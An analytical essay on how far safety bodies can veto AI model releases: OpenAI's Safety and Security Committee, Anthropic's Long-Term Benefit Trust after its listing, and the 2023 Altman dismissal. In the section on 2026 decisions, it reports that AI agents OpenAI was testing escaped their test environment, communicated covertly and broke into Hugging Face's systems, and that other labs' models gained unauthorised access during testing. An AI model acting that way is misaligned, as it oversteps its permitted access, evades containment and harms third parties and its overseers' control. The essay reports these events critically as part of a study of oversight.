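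The committee still needs people who can use these rights, and its own members serve part-time. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion, added to the critics' concern. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. That may read too much into one answer, because the question was about research, and a committee can review the company's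 safety work without employing researchers to repeat it.

Under OpenAI's 2024 plan, company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and committee members would meet regularly with the safety and security teams. This gives the committee access to the people who know the models best, but it also means that most of what the committee learns comes from employees of the company whose releases it judges. A small independent staff could check selected results and ask questions that management had not anticipated.

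### Who sits on the committee

In November 2025 the SSC had four members. Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board. The other three also sat on the company's board: retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would attend meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer. If nobody else has joined or left, three of the committee's five members still serve on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

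Christiano's appointment also fulfilled OpenAI's promise that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. He was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had appointed two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, in July 2026, but put them on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, accepted that OpenAI had met the requirement but called it the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors still served on both boards.

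Christiano seems unlikely to approve everything management proposes. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. But he wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify.

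OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards by saying it avoids "fragmented governance" and advances the mission and commercial success together. This defense has some merit, because a committee member who also sits on the company's board hears about products early and can object before the company has spent heavily on a launch. The mission-only duty also reduces the conflict between the two roles, since directors who hold both must ignore profit on safety questions in each.

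It cannot remove the directors' outside interests, though. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano's arrival as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, whose company runs Poe, a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, but the board decides which directors qualify.

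### What investors could do about a refusal

Suppose the committee refuses to approve a model that every stockholder except the Foundation wants released. At an ordinary company, those stockholders could replace the board. At OpenAI, a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove company directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the charter prevents stockholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

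If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the investors need about 90% of the remaining shares to remove directors. On a board of nine, they could remove three, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The committee would not change, because it belongs to a separate organisation. If the investors removed D'Angelo from the company's board, for example, he could stay on the Foundation's board and keep his seat on the committee.

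Changing the charter would be no easier. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission article, which contains the mission-only duty, or to sell material assets. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares and, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. Approval is also required for any charter or bylaw change that disproportionately harms the Class N holder's rights, "including by way of merger or otherwise". That wording prevents the company from using a merger to avoid the approval requirement, which was the issue in *Avatex*.

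The committee's own approval right is somewhat less secure, because it comes from a contract rather than from the Class N shares, and a conflicting charter amendment could override it. The Foundation could veto an amendment that harmed it "in its capacity as a holder of Class N Common Stock", but the company might argue that the amendment harmed the Foundation only as a party to the contract. The Foundation would still have a strong practical defence, because it appoints the directors who would have to propose the amendment.

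The Foundation's board is the greater threat to the veto. It can give up the Class N shares, and it can make material changes to the committee's authority after notifying California. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. Abolishing the power would therefore breach the memorandum. But the board might narrow the power, for instance by requiring a larger majority of the committee to halt a release, and argue that the power still existed. It might also appoint members less willing to halt releases, which the memorandum does not prevent as long as the chair stays off the company's board.

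If an ordinary majority is enough, six of the nine dual directors could do either. Stripping the committee of its power in order to please investors would violate their fiduciary duties to the mission and the public. Their motive could be hard to prove, particularly if they sincerely believed the committee was blocking a beneficial product.

The overlap also complicates enforcement. If the company ignored the committee's refusal, the Foundation's directors would have to enforce its contract against a company they also govern. They might hesitate to sue over a release they had supported, which would leave the matter to the attorneys general.

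A defiant chief executive would be hard to remove as well. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman by a simple majority, though he soon returned. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), documents from the Musk trial show that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees. Altman is the only employee on the board of nine, so six of the other eight would have to vote to dismiss him, and three could block it. The Foundation could first replace the directors who refused, but most of its board members would be voting on their own seats on the company's board or those of their colleagues.

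### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain safety measures. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

He was more forthcoming in court in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quoted his testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He testified that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which had ended up delaying the model. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

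This is good evidence that the committee affects releases, and Not For Private Gain listed OpenAI as compliant on this point. It is much weaker evidence that the veto would survive a serious dispute. The testimony that nobody resisted the delays is consistent with management regarding the committee's decisions as binding, but also with the committee asking only for delays that management found tolerable.

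Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. If a release needs the committee's final review, a member can easily postpone it by asking for another set of test results, without accusing anyone of recklessness or forcing a confrontation. Outsiders also have little to examine, because a two-week delay for missing data looks much like any other delay.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or for what reasons. It also has not disclosed whether the two formal requests came before or after the 2025 restructuring, or whether the committee has ever refused a release outright. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse it, and members may speak more freely in private. But OpenAI could publish the number and length of the delays without revealing anything hazardous.

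OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to disclose these facts. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a fully public report at least once a year, which made the first one due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September and asked OpenAI to include the committee's resources, its use of its powers and the text of the 2024 board resolution. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could arguably comply without mentioning the committee.

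### Management's decisions and the committee's in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI had to weigh safety against speed in several decisions. Some were about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor. According to the public record, the company's staff and executives made most of these decisions.

| Decision | Who acted, as far as the public record shows | The committee's disclosed part |
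|---|---|---|
| Continuing cyber tests before the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI staff | None |
| Investigating the attack | The company | Oversight of the investigation |
| Pausing some training and testing in August and September | The company | None |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | The company | Final authority over the release, but no published decision |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | None |

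In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were communicating, but did not understand the significance. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After another problem in early July, the company made repairs and resumed testing, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

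Nobody has disclosed whether the SSC knew about the earlier warnings. If staff did not tell the committee, it lacked the information it needed to use a veto. If it knew and let the tests continue, it either judged badly or misunderstood its own powers. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but this describes only its role afterwards. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent security incidents by the time it was published.

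*Not For Private Gain* argued that the incident was foreseeable and that it cast doubt on whether the company was considering only its mission in safety decisions. California later sued both the company and the Foundation. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The state still has to prove these allegations.

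The committee may not deserve much of the blame. Five part-time members cannot approve every internal test, and models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. It would be fairer to ask whether the committee had reviewed the rules for such tests, and whether staff had to tell it when a model escaped. OpenAI has not publicly answered either question.

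In August, after the attack, OpenAI announced that a significant number of workloads involving Astra would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements. It paused work again in September. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* described an essay by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company, which said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a real competitive disadvantage. No known public record shows the committee ordering either pause. Management appears to have accepted commercial losses for the sake of safety, which counts in its favour, but a voluntary pause does not show whether the committee could force one on an unwilling management.

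The release of GPT-6 Astra in early September is the clearest case in which the committee must have had a say. According to Сизов, the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. It therefore either approved the release or chose not to stop it, but OpenAI has not published the committee's reasoning or any conditions the committee imposed.

The committee's judgment was especially important here because OpenAI's written rules were incomplete. The Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide when a model is safe to release, did not specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest risk level. OpenAI was supposed to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company had classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity without first updating the framework, and was improvising its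 protections. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. The committee can halt a release regardless of the framework's thresholds, but the public cannot tell how carefully it examined Astra.

Later that month Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. This could have been a third formal delay by the committee, a decision by Altman and his executives, or an agreement between the committee and the executives. No known public account describes the committee's role.

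### Whether the veto would survive a stock market listing

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a news report cited in Not For Private Gain. The Class N rights should survive a listing. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, they last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum has no provision ending them when the company's stock begins to trade. A listing that creates a new class of shares with votes on directors could need the Foundation's approval. California would receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to a material reduction in its Class N rights.

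The committee's approval right is less certain because it depends on the unpublished contract. A listing does not normally cancel a company's contracts, since the company remains the same legal entity. But agreements between companies and their major stockholders often expire when the stock starts trading, and outsiders cannot check whether this one does. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contractual rights would continue.

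Selling new shares in a listing would also dilute the Foundation's ordinary shares. If its share of the votes fell from 26% to 15%, the other stockholders would need about 78% of the remaining shares to remove a director, instead of 90%. They could still remove only a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would still name the replacements.

If OpenAI lists its shares, investors might press for clearer limits on the committee, because an unexplained power to halt the company's main products is a financial risk. The Foundation's board could refuse them. A listing might also make public which decisions the committee can veto. American securities rules generally require a company to file its material contracts with its prospectus, and the committee's contract might count as one.

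## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and shareholders?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors, so it can outvote the founders and shareholders on the board. But it can't veto a model release. To stop one, the trustees need a majority of the board to agree. Their powers are also at some risk, since under the original rules a large enough stockholder vote could change the trust without their consent. The November 2026 listing changed how votes are distributed, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and studied the prospectus in detail, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

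### What the trust holds

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, traced it to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that this legal status doesn't make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to side with it. Anthropic wanted the trust to do both when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company.

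The LTBT is a purpose trust, which means it serves a goal rather than particular people. In an ordinary trust, those people could sue the trustees for mismanaging the property held for them. The LTBT's goal, which is also Anthropic's public benefit, is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but allows it to elect directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they shouldn't lose money if a release is delayed. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns about a quarter of the company it oversees.

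A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to enforce its terms against the trustees. Morley and colleagues gave this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the equity for long enough. Investors could not normally use such a right to control the trust, because it helps only against trustees who break the trust's rules. An investor could not sue merely because the trust elected a cautious director. They might have a better case if the trustees ignored profit altogether, because the lawyers wrote that trustees must help the company combine profit with its mission.

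The trust gained its board seats in stages based on time and how much money the company raised. It expected to fill its first seat in autumn 2023 and to be able to elect a majority by 2027. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that Anthropic had not confirmed whether the trust had filled even that first seat. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

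If the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider too dangerous, they can ask the directors they elected to oppose it. If those directors refuse, the trust can replace them, but their successors may approve the release too. All of this has to happen before the release, which might be only days away.

The trustees may not hear of the release in time, either. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary product launch, in which customers use a model on Anthropic's servers, might not count as a transfer. Anthropic's safety policy partly filled this gap by requiring management to share its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards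 with the trust before a release.

### Who owns and votes the five classes of shares

Anthropic sold stock to the public at $83 a share, and the stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Buyers received Class A shares, one of five classes that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
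|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
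| T | The trust | Electing and removing its own directors, and generally nothing else | No |

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the number of votes attached to the founders' single Class F share adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the general vote. If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic later issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' share rises to about 12.05 billion votes. Investors therefore cannot dilute the founders' voting power by buying new stock.

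Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can normally direct the whole 50.1% share, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided that enough Class A holders take part. For example, three founders might favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstain. If the Class A votes then split 60–40 in favour, the Class F votes would split the same way, so public investors would decide the matter.

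The founders also own Class A shares, which each of them can vote as they like. When they agree, they therefore control somewhat more than 50.1% of the general vote.

Anthropic's biggest commercial partners have little say in the company relative to how much they have invested. Zinner put Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N. These partners and other suppliers have some influence over Anthropic's financing through their contracts, but they cannot vote on the three directors whom ordinary stockholders help elect. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, and the buyer then holds the votes.

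### Four seats against three

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. If every Class A holder opposed the founders' candidates, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The trust fills the other four seats, and neither the founders nor the public can vote on them.

The trust's four directors can outvote the other three on ordinary decisions. They could halt a release or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, even if every founder and investor objected. Amodei would probably stay on the board after a dismissal, because his seat depends on stockholders, not the trust. His successor would then answer to a board that still included him. The founders would also still hold most of the general votes.

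This majority is less secure than it looks because one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, as Zinner pointed out. If the approval never came, the seat would stay empty and the board would split three to three.

Anthropic had a vacancy like this in the months before its listing. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. loops listed the six remaining directors. Three held the trust's seats: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi, held the others. The charter then let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's three directors could have all voted to delay a release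 and still lost.

If the listed company has kept that rule, a single empty seat would shift final say from the trust to the chief executive. The trustees can largely prevent this by filling their seats promptly, which they have not always done. Some of the delay may have been justified, since strong candidates often need time to sell competing investments or leave other posts.

Changing the charter or selling the company normally requires both a board decision and a stockholder vote. The trust's directors could therefore refuse to propose a merger that the founders wanted, and the founders could vote down one that the trust's directors proposed. These vetoes protect the status quo well, but they do not protect the public from a release that the board allows, because stockholders do not vote on releases.

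### Can stockholders change the trust?

Anthropic calls the stockholders' power to change the trust a failsafe. It was meant to reassure investors, who were putting billions into a company whose board they would eventually not control. Morley and colleagues described it as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions.

After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, when the company was valued at more than $80 billion, Anthropic's investors wanted to know whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. If the trust could never surprise investors, though, it could not do much to restrain them.

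Stein-Perlman argued that nobody could judge the trust without knowing the size of the required vote, which Anthropic had described only as "sufficiently large supermajorities". If Amazon and Google held many of the votes, a few profit-minded investors might reach the threshold together. They might not even have to vote, since trustees who expected to lose their powers over an unpopular decision might avoid making one. He objected to the secrecy, which he took as a sign that the undisclosed terms were weak. He did not argue that the trust should be as strong as possible.

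That inference was reasonable but not conclusive, because companies keep many agreements private out of habit or legal caution. Stein-Perlman later examined the charter and tentatively concluded that its threshold was reasonable, but he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

The Longterm Wiki's machine-generated entry on the trust's amendment threshold (2026) gives part of the old rule. Until November 2025, stockholders could use the failsafe either by gathering 75% of the voting power, not counting non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares, or through an alternative that depended on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The founders thus had a special role in the failsafe well before the listing, since with enough of the preferred investors on their side, they would not have needed 75% of all the votes.

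By October 2026 the charter contained no way for other stockholders to override the trust, according to loops. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. loops inferred that any failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Where the rule is written matters as much as the percentage. A class vote lets the trust block a charter amendment that would weaken its Class T share. But if the trust agreement allows stockholders to rewrite the trust itself, they could leave the share unchanged and change who controls it, for example by replacing the trustees. The new trustees could then elect directors the stockholders liked. None of this would require a class vote, because the charter would not be amended.

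A second private document could weaken the trust without any vote. The charter in force before the listing mentioned a voting agreement that the trust appeared to be party to. As loops pointed out, the agreement might require the trust to choose directors in a certain way. Many private companies have such agreements, often to guarantee investors the seats they negotiated, so this one may be harmless. But if it obliged the trust to accept management's candidates, the trust's four seats would give it very little power.

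### Founders and employees after the listing

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. If he is right, the listing gave Anthropic's insiders a power over the trust that outside investors lack.

The cover of Anthropic's registration statement is consistent with this reading. Founders have one class of votes and other employees have another. The employees' Class E shares have no economic value and serve only to vote on a few matters, plausibly including the trust's future. But the cover does not list those matters or specify the majority required, so it does not confirm that founders and employees can act without the public shareholders, or that the old 75% threshold still applies.

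The missing details could change the answer. If the rule required 75% of today's general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of all Class A votes. Their own Class A shares would cover part of that, but public investors who voted together could stop them. If the rule instead required separate approval from Class F and Class E, public investors would have no say, and only the employees could stop the founders.

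Employees might be a better check than investors in some disputes. Many know the models well, and some joined Anthropic because of its safety mission. But they also work for the founders, and many hold ordinary stock that would lose value if the trust blocked an important product. Their power to block a change would also depend on the majority required. If 5,000 employees had one vote each, 1,667 could block a change that needed a two-thirds majority, while blocking one that needed a simple majority would take 2,500.

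The listing addressed one of Stein-Perlman's concerns. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock, but their Class N shares carry no general vote, so the two companies could not help change the trust unless the failsafe or the law specifically counted those shares.

### How trustees get and lose their seats

The trust has five trustee seats, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose new members by majority vote, as Zinner reported, so three of the four in office can fill the vacancy. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

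Stockholders and management don't vote on the appointment of new trustees, but the trustees must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Because the trust makes Anthropic a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement that independent directors control nominations. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

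A company would reasonably want notice of a candidate so that it can check for conflicts of interest, and notice does not give it a veto. But it lets the founders object before the trustees decide, and trustees who work closely with the company may be reluctant to ignore their objections.

Trustees serve one-year terms, so they can easily remove a colleague who does the job badly by not renewing the appointment. But a lone trustee who wanted to replace directors over a safety dispute could also be gone within a year if the others disagreed. Stockholders generally cannot remove trustees this way because they have no vote on renewals.

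Neil Buddy Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research organisation. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in April 2024 and joined OpenAI's safety committee more than two years later.

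### What happens when founders leave

The founders' power can become more concentrated as some of them leave. If four of the seven leave, the Class F share still has 50.1% of the general vote. Two of the remaining three founders can then direct its votes, so they could choose three of Anthropic's seven directors.

The arrangement starts to end only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, as Libnanews explained. The whole process takes about 18 months. The share can also disappear earlier, for instance if Founder LLC dissolves.

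Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders elect the three directors the founders used to choose. If the Class T share still exists, the trust continues to elect the other four. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will then run Anthropic. The trust already elects a majority of the board, so it would become more powerful mainly because it would no longer face a united group of founders with half of the general votes, years of shared experience and senior jobs at the company.

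The board would also change to staggered terms, with directors split into three groups of similar size and each serving three years. This would slow a hostile investor, but it could also restrict the trust. By default, the trust would need cause to remove a director, and voting to release a risky model would probably not count. To keep its main power, the trust needs a charter that lets it remove its own directors without cause.

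Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. According to KSL, if someone without a commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. They would keep their duty to balance profit with the public interest, but nobody independent would be choosing them. Anthropic said it wanted flexibility in case circumstances changed. This is sensible for a company that hopes to outlast its founders, but it means Anthropic does not treat the trust as permanent.

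### The board's safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold trust-elected seats, so the founders cannot use the general vote to remove them from the board. KSL named the members but did not describe any power to stop a release. Delaware law would allow a committee with that name to be anything from a discussion group to the final authority on releases.

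If the board gave the committee full authority over releases, the committee's two members could together stop a model that the founders wanted to launch. The three directors elected by the general vote could not take that authority away unless at least one of the trust's four directors joined them. Anthropic could therefore create a fairly durable veto with an ordinary board resolution, as long as the trust kept its seats filled and its directors stayed united.

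If the committee only reviews risks and reports to the board, it must persuade other directors to block a release. Its members could still demand test results and put their objections on record, and the other five directors would find it awkward to approve a release that both committee members opposed.

### Who can change the Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it should have before it continues. The first version, published in September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's listing, employees repeatedly told one critic that the policy bound them to a mast. They were referring to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens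 without steering toward them.

The policy was less binding than the comparison to Ulysses suggests. Ulysses could not untie himself, but Anthropic's board could change the policy by an ordinary vote. The board had to consult the trust first but did not need its consent.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If Anthropic followed its usual procedure, the board approved this change after hearing from the trust. Neither Anthropic nor the trust appears to have published the trustees' advice.

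The trustees may have supported the change, or they may have opposed it without thinking it serious enough to justify replacing directors. The trust gained its right to a fourth seat, and so to elect a majority, that same month, but that majority may not have been in place when the board acted. In any case, the trust did not prevent the company from weakening its best-known safety commitment.

This is not necessarily a failure, because reasonable trustees could accept the argument against pausing alone. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to less careful competitors without slowing the field, and it would then have less influence over industry standards and regulation. Anthropic still seems to hold this view. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the rest of the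 industry does too.

A commitment that a company drops when it becomes expensive gives the public little protection, even if the company has good reasons for dropping it. Anthropic could have bound future boards to the pledge by putting it in the charter and requiring the trust's consent to change it, but it would have given up flexibility that it later wanted.

The trust may have other ways to influence how Anthropic applies the policy. *The Filing*, a post by thesythesis.ai on a programmers' website, claims that the trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. If so, the trustees could challenge management's assessment before they had to decide whether to replace anyone. An outside review would not stop a release unless the board acted on it.

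### Does the design protect safety or the founders?

Anthropic argues that the founders should have so many votes because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. All seven left OpenAI to start the company, and they have stayed together for five years. Stock market investors have no such record, and many will want higher profits within a few years. A founder who wants to use the Class F share needs to persuade at least three others, whereas Elon Musk alone has this kind of control at SpaceX.

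The founders are hardly neutral, though. They are close colleagues, two of them are siblings, and they would often be judging their own management. Each also has about 241 million to 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express. At the offering price, each founder's stake would be worth roughly $20 billion before the cost of exercising the options. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal incentive but does not remove it. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion, and might want the donated shares to be worth more too.

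In *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, a business ethics professor called the trust the best mechanism left for holding AI leaders to their missions, and worried that founder control would surpass it after the listing. The board seats alone do not support this worry. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and preferred investors elected one. Now the founders can fill all three seats, so they gained the investors' seat, while the trust kept its four. The worry is much more justified if Mowshowitz is right about the failsafe, because the founders could then threaten the body that elects the majority of the board.

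Mowshowitz also described the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of its appointees partly support this criticism. The directors it had elected by October 2026 had run Netflix, run Novartis or worked in the White House. Such experience is useful for dealing with investors, regulators and a powerful chief executive, but less so for deciding whether a test has missed a dangerous ability. Directors who cannot judge this themselves have to rely on the employees whose work they oversee.

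Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and experienced outsiders can hire technical advisers. A board of AI researchers could have its own problems, since many of them have worked for an AI company or hope to. The more serious weakness is that neither the trust's purpose nor the directors' duties put safety first. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* contrasts this with OpenAI, whose directors have a duty only to the mission. Anthropic's directors may count investors' losses as a reason not to delay a model, and a trust-elected director who approved a release for that reason would be doing the job the charter describes.

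## How can investors and staff defeat a veto without the votes to remove it?

Investors and staff can defeat a safety veto by threatening to withhold something the company can't do without, such as money, computing power or their own work. The safety body keeps its legal powers, but using them might destroy the company. OpenAI's nonprofit board was in this position in November 2023 after it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and it took him back within five days.

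### Five days in November 2023

At the time, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business, and investors had no vote on the board's membership. Four of its six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

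- Friday 17 November: The board announced that it had removed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.
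- Monday 20 November: Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board brought him back. Sutskever signed their letter too.
- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board.

Legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) noted in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed.

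### What the directors objected to

Early accounts often treated Altman's dismissal as a dispute about AI safety, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) also mentioned that explanation. In May 2026, witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* put more emphasis on whether the directors could believe what Altman told them.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that alleged a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley testified to similar concerns and said OpenAI's senior leaders had raised some of their own (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

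Safety was part of the dispute because the board depended on Altman for information about releases, and it could not stop a release it didn't know about. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that release.

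The directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, partly because they doubted that they could supervise releases at all. None of this testimony describes them trying to block a model.

Altman denied deceiving the board and blamed some of the accusations on misunderstandings. Several witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Sutskever and Murati had founded competing companies, and Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, which makes her criticism harder to dismiss as hostility. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. His case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had judged Altman fairly.

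### Why a board with full legal authority lost

The board could decide who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there. Microsoft made it easy to leave by promising jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, so they could move together and carry on with similar work. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power.

Staff also had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, investors began pulling out of such sales after the dismissal and considered valuing their own holdings at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

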